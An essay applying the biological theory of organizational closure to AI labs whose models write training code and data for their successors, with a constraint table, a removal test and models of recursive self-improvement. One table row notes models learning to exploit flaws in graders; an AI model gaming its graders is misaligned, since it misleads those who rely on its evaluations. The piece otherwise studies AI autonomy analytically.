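# Whether AI systems that maintain and train their successors make AI labs self-producing

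## What organizational closure is, and why the question arises for AI labs

AI labs now use their existing models to build new ones. A current model writes code for training its successor, produces some of the training data, and repairs failed training runs. Once in service, the successor does the same work for the model after it. Theoretical biologists have studied a similar arrangement, called organizational closure, for decades. The parts of a living cell make and maintain one another, and the cell lasts only as long as they keep doing so. The resemblance might be superficial, but it is worth checking because several philosophers of biology hold that a closed system with distinct parts has its own functions and norms, and their criteria are explicit enough to apply to things other than organisms.

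The plainest examples come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of its training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time across the running jobs until it isolated an obscure debugging flag as the cause, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two or three days. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) had announced a coding model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The phrase is loose, because the team used early versions of the model to debug the training, manage the deployment and diagnose test results, and later versions benefited. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes that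 language models already write code and training data that go into other language models, and he calls this a first step towards producing their own components.

People are still involved in all of these cases. Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, but staff still choose what to work on. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet."

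### How a large model is made and run

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start out more or less random. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Repeating this step over an enormous quantity of text, on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, produces a model that can write prose and code. Hintze's smallest example, a program of 1,791 bytes, consists of some setup, the training data, a description of the network and a training loop, though at commercial scale each of these occupies whole teams. Developers then train the model further, on worked examples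 and on tasks that they can grade, and test it. To deploy the model, the company copies the resulting file onto servers in data centres, where other software passes users' requests to the model, returns its output, and adds or drops machines as traffic changes. If that software also carries out commands that the model writes, such as editing a document or starting a program, the model works as an agent, and this is how it can take part in building another model. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights; that takes more training.

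### What one would like to know

Does a lab, together with its machines, produce itself in the sense that a cell does? Which of its needs must people still supply? And would the models inside such a system acquire norms of their own, meaning standards of success and failure that do not simply come from the people who built them?

Published answers already conflict. *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) argues that the data centre is alive. Hintze, more cautiously, thinks that language models come close to satisfying one well-known definition of life, on which a living thing is a network that produces its own components and boundary, but he adds that a model did not build its own boundary, which is a file on somebody's machine. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that no purely computational process could realise closure or generate norms, because whether a device computes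 anything depends on how an observer interprets its states. If that objection is sound, it applies to a model considered as software. It seems weaker against a lab considered as chips, buildings and stored data, since whether those things renew one another does not depend on anyone's interpretation.

Organizational closure is hard to discuss further without a definition that states its conditions. The definition that best fits this case comes from *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009). The three philosophers wanted to know what it means for a heart to have a function, and did not have computers in mind.

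### Functions, and two older accounts of them

The heart's function is to pump blood. It also makes a thumping noise, but that is ordinarily not one of its functions. Naming the heart's function partly explains why hearts exist. It also sets a standard, so a heart that pumps badly counts as defective. A theory of functions has to account for both the explanation and the standard without tacitly assuming a designer.

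Dispositional accounts identify a part's function with its present contribution to some capacity of the larger system. Mossio and colleagues object that this definition is too broad, because a hurricane's components contribute to its capacities, yet nobody ascribes functions to them. They also object that such accounts draw no principled line between a part that works and one that malfunctions. On the selected-effects account, a heart's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier hearts. A heart then malfunctions when it fails to do what its predecessors survived by doing, but its function becomes a fact about ancestry, with no bearing on what the heart contributes to the animal now. Mossio and colleagues want to ground both the explanation of a part's function and the standard for its malfunction in the system's present organization.

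*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) traces the idea from Immanuel Kant to the psychologist Jean Piaget. In 1790, Kant described organisms as natural purposes whose parts produce and maintain one another. Piaget combined closure of a system's organization with openness to matter and energy. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave the name autopoiesis, or self-making, to a network that regenerates its own components, though they denied that such a network has goals. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called an organism closed to efficient causation, meaning that it makes all of its own efficient causes, such as the enzymes that speed up its reactions.

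### Self-maintenance and closure in a candle flame

A system maintains itself when its activity helps preserve the conditions it needs to exist. Even a simple physical system such as a candle flame does this. Burning wax vapour releases heat, which keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporizes more wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. The flame therefore keeps burning and releasing heat.

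Mossio and colleagues describe this as a loop between two levels. Many small reactions generate a large-scale pattern, the flame, and the flame sustains the reactions. In 2009 they called any loop of this kind organizational closure. The loop makes the flame's activity necessary for the flame to exist, but not sufficient, since the wax and oxygen must already be there. Mossio and colleagues insist that self-maintenance has nothing to do with independence from the environment. Hintze makes a similar point about self-replication, noting that no known organism supplies all of its own building blocks, energy and space. Buying electricity therefore does not by itself prevent an AI lab from being self-producing.

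Later work tightened the definition. For Mossio and Bich, closure is a relation among constraints, that is, things that channel a process and come through it intact, as an enzyme does with a chemical reaction. A system is closed when its constraints depend on one another for their existence. The water cycle shows what this rules out. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes, and clouds form from the lakes, so there is certainly a circle. But the lie of the land steers the water, and the water cycle did not make the lie of the land. (Rivers do dig their beds, Mossio and Bich concede; the cycle would go round even if they did not.)

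Flames are weak candidates for closure under the stricter definition. A flame generates at most one constraint, the flame itself, and Mossio and Bich report that specialists disagree about whether it does even that. *A Matter of Time* (2026) denies that flames have closure, because a flame does not produce and repair the constraints that sustain it. The stricter definition has some bearing on AI labs, where models produce data and code that go into new models. This circle could still be like the water cycle, with people supplying the constraints from outside, as slopes do for flowing water.

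### Why the flame has no functional parts

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues still counted the flame as closed, but they held that nothing in it has a function because it lacks differentiation. A system is differentiated when it produces distinct parts that help maintain it in distinct ways. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, and one cannot separate what one molecule does to maintain the flame from what another does.

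For Mossio and colleagues, a system that maintains itself has functional parts only if those parts contribute in different ways. Suppose a chemical system has only one kind of catalyst, a molecule that speeds up a reaction, and that all it does is make copies of itself. The system maintains itself, but its parts all make the same contribution, so it makes no sense to assign them functions. Now suppose some of the catalysts start to make a second kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the rest and keeps the raw materials concentrated. The system now produces two kinds of component with different roles, and Mossio and colleagues assign a function to each. By the same reasoning, a language model that only copied its weight file from one server to the next would persist, but this would not give it functional parts.

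A living cell, unlike the flame, makes structures that help it in different ways. The membrane keeps the substances of metabolism at workable concentrations, and the DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. It is essential that the cell makes these structures itself. A car also has parts with different jobs, but it has produced none of them.

### Three conditions for a function

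Put together, closure and differentiation give a definition. A part has a function if, and only if:

1. it contributes to the maintenance of the system's organization;
2. it comes into being, and stays in being, under constraints that the system exerts;
3. the system is differentiated.

The heart meets all of these conditions. It helps maintain the organism by pumping blood, which brings nutrients to the cells, removes waste, and steadies the body's temperature and acidity. The organism in turn grew the heart and feeds it, and the heart would not survive the organism's death. The organism also produces many other structures that help maintain it in different ways. Pumping blood therefore explains both what the heart is for and why the animal has one, since without circulation the animal and its heart would die.

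The second condition excludes things that help to keep an animal alive but that the animal does not produce, such as oxygen, food and gravity. Mossio and colleagues call such things useful rather than functional, even when they are indispensable. The distinction carries over to a lab fairly easily. A chip that the lab buys from an outside manufacturer would be useful to it, as food is to an animal, but not functional, however badly the lab needs it. A part can also satisfy the second and third conditions and fail the first. A diseased heart that no longer pumps properly is still the organism's own product in a differentiated system, so it is dysfunctional, which a stone in the same place would not be.

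A part can be functional without being indispensable. People can live without sight, though not without circulation, but a sighted person relies on the eyes to get food and move about, and losing them forces a reorganization. Mossio and colleagues call each workable arrangement a regime of self-maintenance, and they define a part's functions relative to a regime. The heart's thumping noise, for example, does nothing in an animal on its own. In a society with doctors, who listen to the noise and treat what they hear, it helps keep the heart in existence and may count as a secondary function. A part's functions therefore depend on where one draws the line around the system, which will matter a great deal when the system is a company with employees.

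### From existence to norms

Mossio and colleagues infer what a self-maintaining system is supposed to do from the fact that it exists only because of what it does. Its activity therefore matters to the system itself, regardless of what an observer finds interesting about it. The system must behave in ways that maintain its conditions of existence, because otherwise it would cease to exist, and those conditions are the norms of its activity. The parts get their norms from the whole, so a heart ought to pump because the organism that makes and maintains it depends on circulation.

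A thermostat has no norms of this kind. It holds a room at a set temperature by correcting deviations, so it has a goal in the sense used in cybernetics, the theory of control by feedback. But someone chose the temperature, and the thermostat's existence does not depend on the room's warmth. Mossio and Bich give the example of a knife, whose purpose comes from its maker or user and is not to maintain the knife. They call such purposes extrinsic and those of organisms intrinsic, because an organism's goal and its existence coincide. By this test, the objective on which a developer trains a language model is extrinsic. It remains open whether being part of a closed system would also give the model a norm of another kind.

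The word "norms" has a weak sense here. On the 2009 definition, closure is enough for norms, with or without differentiation, so a candle flame seems to have them too, though nobody supposes that a flame wants to go on burning. Mossio and Bich accept the general implication that if flames and hurricanes really do constrain themselves, they have intrinsic purposes, although their parts have no functions. Some philosophers also doubt that a claim about what would make a system cease to exist can support a claim about what it ought to do, and that dispute bears directly on AI models.

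### Artefacts

Mossio and colleagues expected their account to cover artefacts as well as organs, but they postponed the detailed examination they thought artefacts would need. They also left open whether a nonliving system could be closed and differentiated, though they noted that every known example is alive. Five years later, Mossio and Bich judged closure beyond biology highly unlikely, because they thought only very complex chemical structures could channel energy and matter well enough to keep a closed network going. But they were considering physical and chemical systems that arise without help from organisms. An AI lab is not such a system, so their judgement does not settle the case.

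A footnote in the 2009 paper contrasts organs with artefacts. An organism both produces its heart and maintains it. A self-maintaining organization also produces artefacts, but they do not depend on it for upkeep: a knife in a drawer remains a knife. An AI model is hard to classify under this distinction. Its weights can sit on a disk much as the knife sits in a drawer, but the running service depends from hour to hour on power, cooling, working chips and software that people or, by now, automated systems have to repair.

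## An AI lab drawn as a network of constraints

To work out which parts of a lab last, which wear out and what replaces them, we need definitions that take time into account. Montévil and Mossio (2015) provide them in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*. They thought the theory of autopoiesis had left closure too vague, because almost any circular chain of changes might seem to qualify. Rosen had been more exact, but his scheme gave biologists little help in identifying the efficient causes in a real cell.

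### What makes something a constraint

Take a process in which A becomes B, such as a chemical reaction. For Montévil and Mossio, a thing C is a constraint on that process at a time scale τ if and only if:

1. at τ, the process goes differently under the influence of C than without it, as far as B is concerned;
2. at τ, the aspects of C that make this difference come through the process unchanged.

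An enzyme meets both conditions. It makes a reaction run much faster, and although it changes briefly when it binds to the reacting molecule, it has detached and returned to its original state by the end of the reaction. Over longer periods it falls apart and the cell has to make another. An enzyme, like anything else, is therefore a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale. Montévil and Mossio use "time scale" to mean the characteristic pace of the process, not how long it continues. A bacterium can digest lactose indefinitely, but the relevant time is how long its enzyme takes to break down a given quantity.

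Model weights fit the definition of a constraint well. A is a prompt, B is the reply, and τ is the seconds or minutes the reply takes. With random weights, the same chips would return gibberish. Producing the reply (inference) does not alter the weights at all, whereas a reaction temporarily alters an enzyme. Training, however, produces the weights. This double role is normal in biology. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* gives the example of an amoeba's outer membrane, which constrains exchanges with the surroundings while the cell continually rebuilds it. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) concludes that constraints are themselves processes, and that closure of constraints is a special case of closure among processes. One can accept this and still distinguish constraints from other processes, provided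 one states the time scale.

A constraint directs a flow without supplying its energy. Montévil and Mossio treat the heart as a constraint, even though it seems to give the blood its kinetic energy. They argue that this energy comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs the release of that energy and is much the same after a beat as before it. Similarly, electricity enters a data centre and leaves as heat, and the chips and weights determine what it does in between.

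Constraints also rarely enable something that would be strictly impossible without them. A reaction could still happen without its enzyme, but it might take centuries, which is too slow to be useful to the cell.

### Dependence between constraints

Since constraints wear out, something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that C₁ depends on C₂ when, considering two time scales together:

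1. C₁ is a constraint at τ₁;
2. C₂ is a constraint, at τ₂, on a process that produces aspects of C₁ which matter for its role at τ₁ and which would not appear without that process.

C₂ is then generative for C₁. An enzyme, for example, depends on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that ribosomes read. Both shape the enzyme's production without being used up. Model weights depend in the same way on the training code, which shapes them over weeks or months and is unchanged when the run ends. They also depend on the chips that training runs on.

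This is narrower than the ordinary sense of dependence. A chip needs electricity to run, but the electricity does not make or repair the chip. The computation and the weights it produces depend on the power supply, but the chip's structure does not.

A constraint can be produced more slowly or more quickly than the process it constrains. Training takes months and yields weights that act within seconds, which Montévil and Mossio would call slow dependence. A model may also spend an afternoon writing a grader, a program that scores other models' answers, which then steers a training run for several weeks. That would be fast dependence. Their biological example of fast dependence is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that the body makes faster than the bone mineral whose formation it controls. They argue that every closed set of constraints must contain both kinds, and *Multiscalar Temporality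 in Human Behaviour*, which applies the framework to psychotherapy, makes the same point. This is because a chain in which each constraint acted more slowly than the one before could never return to its starting point.

Dependence can also be direct or indirect. C₁ depends directly on C₂ if C₂ constrains the last process at τ₂ to contribute to at least one relevant aspect of C₁. Messenger RNA fixes the order of an enzyme's building blocks, but other proteins then help the enzyme mature into its working shape. The enzyme therefore depends directly on those proteins for its shape, and only indirectly on the messenger RNA. Similarly, a model's skill at graded tasks depends directly on the graders in the last stage of training, and indirectly on the text it learned from months earlier.

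### Closure of a set

A set of constraints realises overall closure, according to Montévil and Mossio, if for each constraint in it:

1. that constraint depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set;
2. at least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.

A closed set is strictly closed if it cannot be split into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio's worked example has five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ each depend on others and generate others, so those three form the closed set. C₅ helps generate a member of the set, but nothing in the example generates C₅. C₁ is a product of the set but doesn't help generate any of its members. Montévil and Mossio regard outside constraints such as C₅ as normal. They also argue that closure should be ascribed only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that anyone has described. For example, the heart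 and lungs maintain each other, but the closed system is the whole set of organs.

El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025) infer in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology* that, on this theory, a system's edge lies where mutual dependence stops, which need not be at a physical surface. For an AI lab, then, mutual dependence determines what belongs to the system, not the fence around the data centre or the company's legal form.

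The words "at least one" in the 2015 definition allow a constraint to get one of its relevant aspects from inside the set and everything else from outside. Rosen's condition was stricter. A system is closed in his sense only if one closed path through its diagram includes every efficient cause, as Mossio (2013) explains in *Closure, causal*.

### Twelve constraints in a lab

Biologists have already drawn such networks for particular cases. In *Glycemia Regulation*, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) redescribe the control of blood sugar, which textbooks present as a feedback loop with sensors, a controller and a normal range. They object that the loop takes the normal range as given and obscures how the parts fit into the organism that maintains them. Similarly, an ordinary diagram of a data centre may show the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, moving work as demand changes,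 but not who writes the scheduler or replaces the machines.

*A Matter of Time* sets out a workflow for drawing a fuller picture of such a network. An investigator first states the system's proposed boundary and the phenomenon to explain. For each constraint, the investigator estimates how long it acts, how fast it decays and how fast it regenerates, and records everything that comes from outside the system.

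The table below shows an imaginary lab as a network of constraints. Its durations are order-of-magnitude guesses. The staff's knowledge has a row because other parts depend on it, but the staff themselves count here as outside the system formed by the lab and its machines.

| Constraint | What it acts on, and at what pace | How long it persists | How it decays or goes out of date | What renews it |
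|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inference: seconds to hours | The file, indefinitely with copying; its usefulness, a year or so | Disks fail; the model falls behind current code and facts | Copying saves the file; training produces a new model |
| Training code | Training runs: weeks to months | Months between major rewrites | New chips, software and methods break it or make it wasteful | Models and staff write, review and repair it |
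| Data pipeline | Flow of text and tasks into training: days to months | Months | Sources close or change; old tasks become too easy | Models generate and filter data; staff choose and license sources |
| Graders and tests | Which behaviour training strengthens, and which models go into service: seconds to months | Weeks to months | Models pass everything or learn to exploit flaws | Models draft new ones; staff decide what counts as success |
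| Cluster scheduler | Allocation of jobs to machines: seconds to days | Years, with frequent patches | New hardware brings new kinds of failure | Staff and models patch it |
| Accelerator chips | Computation: far below a second per step | Several years | Heat and wear; newer chips do the same work more cheaply | Plants make new ones; technicians install them |
| Cooling | Removal of heat: seconds to minutes | A decade or two, with upkeep | Pumps wear, pipes leak, filters clog | Technicians and equipment makers |
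| Power supply | Delivery of electricity: continuous | Decades for transformers, years for batteries | Insulation ages, batteries lose capacity | Electricians, utilities and manufacturers |
| Buildings | Movement of air, water and people: hours to days | Decades | Roofs leak; floors and layouts stop suiting new machines | Builders and maintenance crews |
| Staff knowledge | Decisions about what to build and how to handle trouble: minutes to months | Years | People leave, forget or lose practice | Hiring, teaching and doing the work |
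| Contracts and permits | What the lab may buy, build and connect: months to years | One year to several decades | They expire; laws change | Managers, lawyers and officials |
| Money, as a budget | Purchases and wages: days to months | Months to a few years | Spending drains it; investors lose confidence | Customers and investors |

The table lists a lab's budget as a constraint because it persists through many purchases and steers them. Money itself is a doubtful constraint, since the buyer no longer has it after the purchase, which makes it look more like raw material. Montévil and Mossio discuss a comparable case, ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy. A reaction that uses ATP for energy consumes it, so ATP is not a constraint on that reaction. It is a constraint on the larger transfer of energy from one reaction to another, which leaves it unchanged.

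The entry for chips covers the whole fleet. One chip among tens of thousands makes no noticeable difference to a training run, so it fails the first condition for being a constraint. Montévil and Mossio say the same of a single cell in an organ, where only the tissue has a large enough effect to count. They also say that renewal can be repair or replacement, depending on the scale. When the body replaces individual enzymes, it repairs the enzyme population. Likewise, a technician who replaces a dead chip repairs the fleet.

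The weights are also odd because they barely decay. The numbers stay the same as long as somebody copies them off failing disks, but they become less useful. Last year's model may write poor code for this year's cluster even though its weights haven't changed. One could dispute whether that is decay in the biologists' sense, since it depends on which aspects of the weights are relevant. If their function is to write code that works on the lab's present machines, they can fail to perform it while the file is intact.

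### The code path

One short route through the table starts and ends at the weights. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the new code and checks each proposed change for bugs before it goes in, while engineers direct and review the work. If some of this code trains the next model, the new model's weights are then used to help write the next version of the training code, and so on.

The definition can be tested on just two constraints, the weights and the training code. The weights affect the writing of code and are not changed by it. Likewise, the training code affects training and is not changed by it. The weights depend directly on the training code, because it governs every stage of training, including the last. The code depends directly on the weights if an engineer reads the model's draft and leaves it unaltered, because no later process then shapes its text. Any lines the engineer rewrites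 depend on the model only indirectly. The engineer's approval also helps to keep the code in use, but the definition requires direct dependence in only one relevant aspect, and the wording of a single unaltered routine would be enough.

The weights and the training code each generate the other, so the second condition for closure also holds. The pair contains no smaller closed set, because a set of one has no other member to depend on. It also has the required mixture of speeds, since training takes months and a model can write training code in hours. Taken literally, the 2015 definition therefore makes the pair a strictly closed set. Montévil and Mossio prefer the largest such set, which would also include at least the data pipeline, the graders and the scheduler, since models can help write them and they all affect training.

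Treating new weights as a renewal of the old ones is the only step that seems open to serious doubt. A cell replaces an enzyme with another of the same kind, whereas a lab trains a successor to be different from the old model. Because this doubt is about what counts as renewal, it would remain even if models did all the work.

### The chip path

The same weights also depend on the chips that trained them, and a fabrication plant made those chips' circuits. Other manufacturers supply the plant's machines, and people outside the lab run and repair the plant. Nothing in the table produces the plant, so it has the same position as C₅ in Montévil and Mossio's diagram, except that every step of the code path runs on chips made there. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could come to limit AI progress.

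The lab's orders help to keep the chip plant in business, but this link is probably too indirect for the chip path to count as returning to the lab. Montévil and Mossio consider a human group in which some members hunt and others cook. Each relies on the others, but further processes come between the hunting and the upkeep of anybody's body. The dependence on hunting is therefore presumably indirect, so they do not count the group as strictly closed. A lab's payment to a chip maker is at least as remote from the upkeep of the plant, since managers, suppliers and technicians have to turn the money into working machines, so on this reading the lab and the plant are two parties that trade with each other.

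For Rosen, the chip path would rule out closure, because a single efficient cause from outside is enough to break it. The 2015 definition allows the chip path, because the weights need only one direct dependence inside the set, which the training code provides.

### Why the definition lets too much through

A smith's hammer and anvil also pass. The smith forges a hammer on the anvil and shapes the next anvil with the hammer, so each tool owes its form directly to work with the other. Both tools lie idle unless the smith picks them up, but the smith enters the diagram only as an outside constraint, and the definition puts no limit on how much of the work outside constraints may do. (Whether this counts against the theory or only against so literal a use of it is a separate question. Montévil and Mossio wanted to characterise organisms, and they say explicitly that a closed system need not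 be one.)

The first condition for being a constraint is too easy to meet, because any difference to the outcome can satisfy it. A model that drafts a tenth of the training code slightly sooner than people would have makes a difference. An enzyme also only speeds up a process, but by so much that the cell would die without it. The two cases differ in whether the unaided process would finish in time. Some of the work that models do may already be closer to the enzyme's case. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. This is one engineer's estimate, and a team could have divided the work, but four years would be too long for most software work.

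### The removal test

A stricter test follows from this, with two checks for each constraint. The first is whether something would still renew the constraint before it fails if AI systems contributed nothing to its renewal. The second is whether something would still do so if AI systems contributed as they do now but people contributed nothing.

If a constraint stops being renewed only when people withdraw, the AI systems are helpers, however much of the work they do. If renewal stops only when the AI systems withdraw, they renew the constraint and people have become optional. If renewal stops when either withdraws, each needs the other, and if it continues when either withdraws, either could do the job alone. The smith's tools are helpers, because a smith without an anvil could still beat out a rough hammer on a flat stone, while the tools could make no hammers without the smith.

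*A Matter of Time* includes a similar step in its workflow, in which an investigator interrupts a constraint and watches whether processes inside the system restore, replace or bypass it. A claim of closure loses support if the constraint is dispensable, cannot regenerate, or comes from the experimenter or a host. The removal test interrupts a contributor instead, because in a lab the question is who renews the constraints. Two of the paper's precautions also apply to the removal test. One is to avoid interventions that damage everything at once. Switching off every model in the company would also cut off its income and stop its customer service, and would reveal little about the training code, so the test withholds AI help from one row at a time. The other is to report the results as a profile, with a value between 0 and 1 for the evidence on each constraint, rather than as a single verdict.

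The table's persistence column shows how soon each row's constraint must be renewed. If everybody left a data centre for a weekend, the building, the chips and the code would very probably still be there on Monday, but this would prove nothing, because none of them was due for renewal. Montévil and Mossio argue similarly that a description of closure in an adult mammal has to cover timescales from fractions of a second to a substantial part of the animal's life. For a lab, the range runs from single steps of computation to the decades that a building lasts. A test must also run long enough to use up any spare parts, since technicians or robots could go on replacing chips from a full storeroom for a while after deliveries stop.

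Training code illustrates the test. Without help from AI, the staff would have to write the code themselves, as they did at Anthropic when it built its first models. They would be slower, but could presumably still keep the code in working order. That could change without any advance in AI. One Anthropic employee reports not having written any code for about five months. If enough people lose practice, or never come to understand code that models wrote, the staff may no longer be able to take over in time. Without the staff's contribution, models could go on finding and fixing bugs, but Anthropic still sees large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue, so the code might keep running without remaining fit to train a good successor.

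The results for chips are clearer. Plants made chips before language models existed, so the lab's chip fleet would survive the loss of AI help. Without people, orders and deliveries would end and the fleet would shrink over several years, even if the models still wrote code well. The budget depends on both the models and people. Customers pay for what the lab's models do, so without the models sales would stop and the lab would depend on its investors' willingness to keep funding it. Those customers and investors are people, or companies that people run, so without people the money would stop too.

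## Whether training a successor is self-maintenance, reproduction or only production

The code path closes only if new weights count as a renewal of the old ones, although a lab wants each successor to be different. People describe the training of a successor as the system maintaining itself, the model copying itself, models reproducing, or AI improving itself. These are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others.

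Self-maintenance, reproduction and production can occur separately. A mule can keep itself alive for thirty years, healing its cuts and renewing its blood, and leave no offspring. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine but does nothing to keep any of them running. Pacific salmon reproduce while their bodies run down, because they stop eating when they enter the river to spawn, and they die soon afterwards. A toolmaker may use each lathe to build a more accurate one, which improves the next version although no lathe repairs or copies itself. A factory that builds robots is only producing them, however complicated they are, unless they help to run or repair the factory.

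All of this applies to AI. When demand rises, a lab copies a weight file onto more servers, and the model need not take part. A lab can also use its models to speed up its research while buying all its chips. Much of the public discussion is about this last case, which is the easiest to mistake for closure.

### Recursive self-improvement and the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it in the 2000s, extending an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. In its loosest sense, it means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, as almost any technology does. Other writers require the improvement to accelerate, whether or not people still do some of the work. Anthropic requires full autonomy and describes a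 future in which AI systems build their successors alone, at a pace set largely by the supply of computing power. Even this would not amount to closure, because the systems would still depend on chips made outside that process.

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as labour and computing power for training. Their baseline model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures how little computing power a lab needs to train a model to a given level, so A doubles when the computing power needed halves. Capability, C, is what the resulting model can do. Higher efficiency raises capability, and more capable models help researchers find further gains in efficiency. Past discoveries also directly make later ones easier or harder to find.

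The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by one per cent. Let *a* be the direct link from efficiency to the rate of new improvements, *b* the link from capability to that rate, and *c* the link from efficiency to capability. Acceleration is then self-sustaining if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

while staff and compute stay constant. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress gradually fizzles out. At exactly 1 growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate itself rises. Good had thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion. On this model it might not, because ideas could become harder to find faster than the machines became better at finding them.

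To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three factors. The first, the return to research, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second, capability's response to efficiency, is about 6.5. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. There is almost no direct evidence for the third, how much research effort responds to capability. It must be above roughly 0.15 for the product to exceed 1, which means that a model one point higher on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

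Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives the 9% estimate. With this figure, the three factors multiply to roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

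The estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole gain had come in the last nine points, it would have just reached 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a growth spurt that ends when the other parts limit progress.

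None of this settles whether the lab is closed. "Self-sustaining" here means that outside inputs don't have to grow, but they must still keep coming. Even holding compute constant requires somebody to keep making and installing new chips, because chips last only several years. The inequality could hold in a lab where people replaced every chip and wrote half the code. Conversely, a lab whose models and machines renewed everything, with each generation only as good as the last, would be closed without accelerating, much like an adult animal that maintains itself without growing.

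A richer version of the model adds money. More capable AI systems bring in revenue, which buys compute to train still more capable ones. This loop can accelerate even if algorithms don't improve. But because the lab buys its compute, the chip plant stays outside the lab however fast the loop runs.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. It is the research productivity that a small gain in capability feeds back, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When it is above 1, the effects of a gain grow from one development cycle to the next. It describes how improvements multiply, which can happen without any machine reproducing. The paper also uses the term "operational closure" for the share of a potential gain that survives testing and integration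 and reaches the next system. That share can be high even when people do much of the work, provided they evaluate and integrate the models' contributions efficiently, and it can be low in a highly autonomous lab whose models produce work that fails its tests.

Burtsev's model also separates the strength of the loop from the speed of progress. In the model's simplest form, more staff and compute speed up research without changing the reproduction number. A lab can therefore advance quickly with a weak loop, or slowly at first with a strong one, and its pace doesn't show which parts of the lab renew one another.

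### Functions that span generations

A problem about reproductive functions in biology suggests a more promising way to count training a successor as self-maintenance. On the organizational account, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system that produces it. Semen seems to fail this test, though it would be odd to deny that it has a function. A male animal's body produces semen, but semen does nothing to keep that animal alive. It helps to bring about the offspring, which did not produce it.

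The philosopher Craig Delancey concluded that biology needs two definitions, one for parts that sustain an existing system and one for parts that help produce a new one. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard had treated species and reproductive lineages as self-maintaining systems, in which semen serves the species as the heart serves the animal. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, and that it is hard to see how its organization makes it what it is.

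Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, try to keep a single definition without relying on species. They start from the fact that self-maintenance takes time, during which a body replaces its matter and changes its shape, sometimes as drastically as a caterpillar does. If each stage were a separate system, no system would ever maintain itself, because each would only produce the next. They argue that the stages count as one system because each gets its organization from the previous one through a material connection.

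The same holds for a parent and its offspring. The offspring received its self-maintaining organization from the parent, through living material that was once part of the parent's body. Saborido and colleagues conclude that the two together form an "encompassing" system that lasts longer than either. Semen has a function in the ordinary sense because it helps maintain the system that produces it. They write that the choice between looking at the individual and looking at parent and offspring together is only a question of zooming. They also regard reproduction as the usual form of self-maintenance in early chemical systems. A network that makes its components faster than they decay will grow and divide, one that makes them more slowly will fall apart, and an exact balance is very unlikely.

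On this argument, a model can improve on its predecessor without ruling out reproduction, since an embryo differs from an adult far more than one model differs from the next. But resemblance between generations is not enough. Saborido and colleagues adopt James Griesemer's view that in reproduction some parts of the parent become parts of the offspring, which copying a form does not require. Peter Godfrey-Smith had objected that certain viruses seem to reproduce by having their form copied, without passing on parts. Saborido and colleagues reply that such cases concern molecules, or at most clusters of them, whereas a self-maintaining organization has to pass on a working network of reactions.

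### What persists when a model is retired

A successor trained from scratch contains nothing of its predecessor in Griesemer's sense, because none of its weights have to come from the old model's weights. The old model may have written training code for it or generated some of its data, which can pass on traits. But these contributions are more like a teacher's influence on a pupil than a cell's contribution to its daughter cells. If a developer instead continues training the existing weights, every new weight is an adjusted old one, but this looks more like one model developing than a model reproducing.

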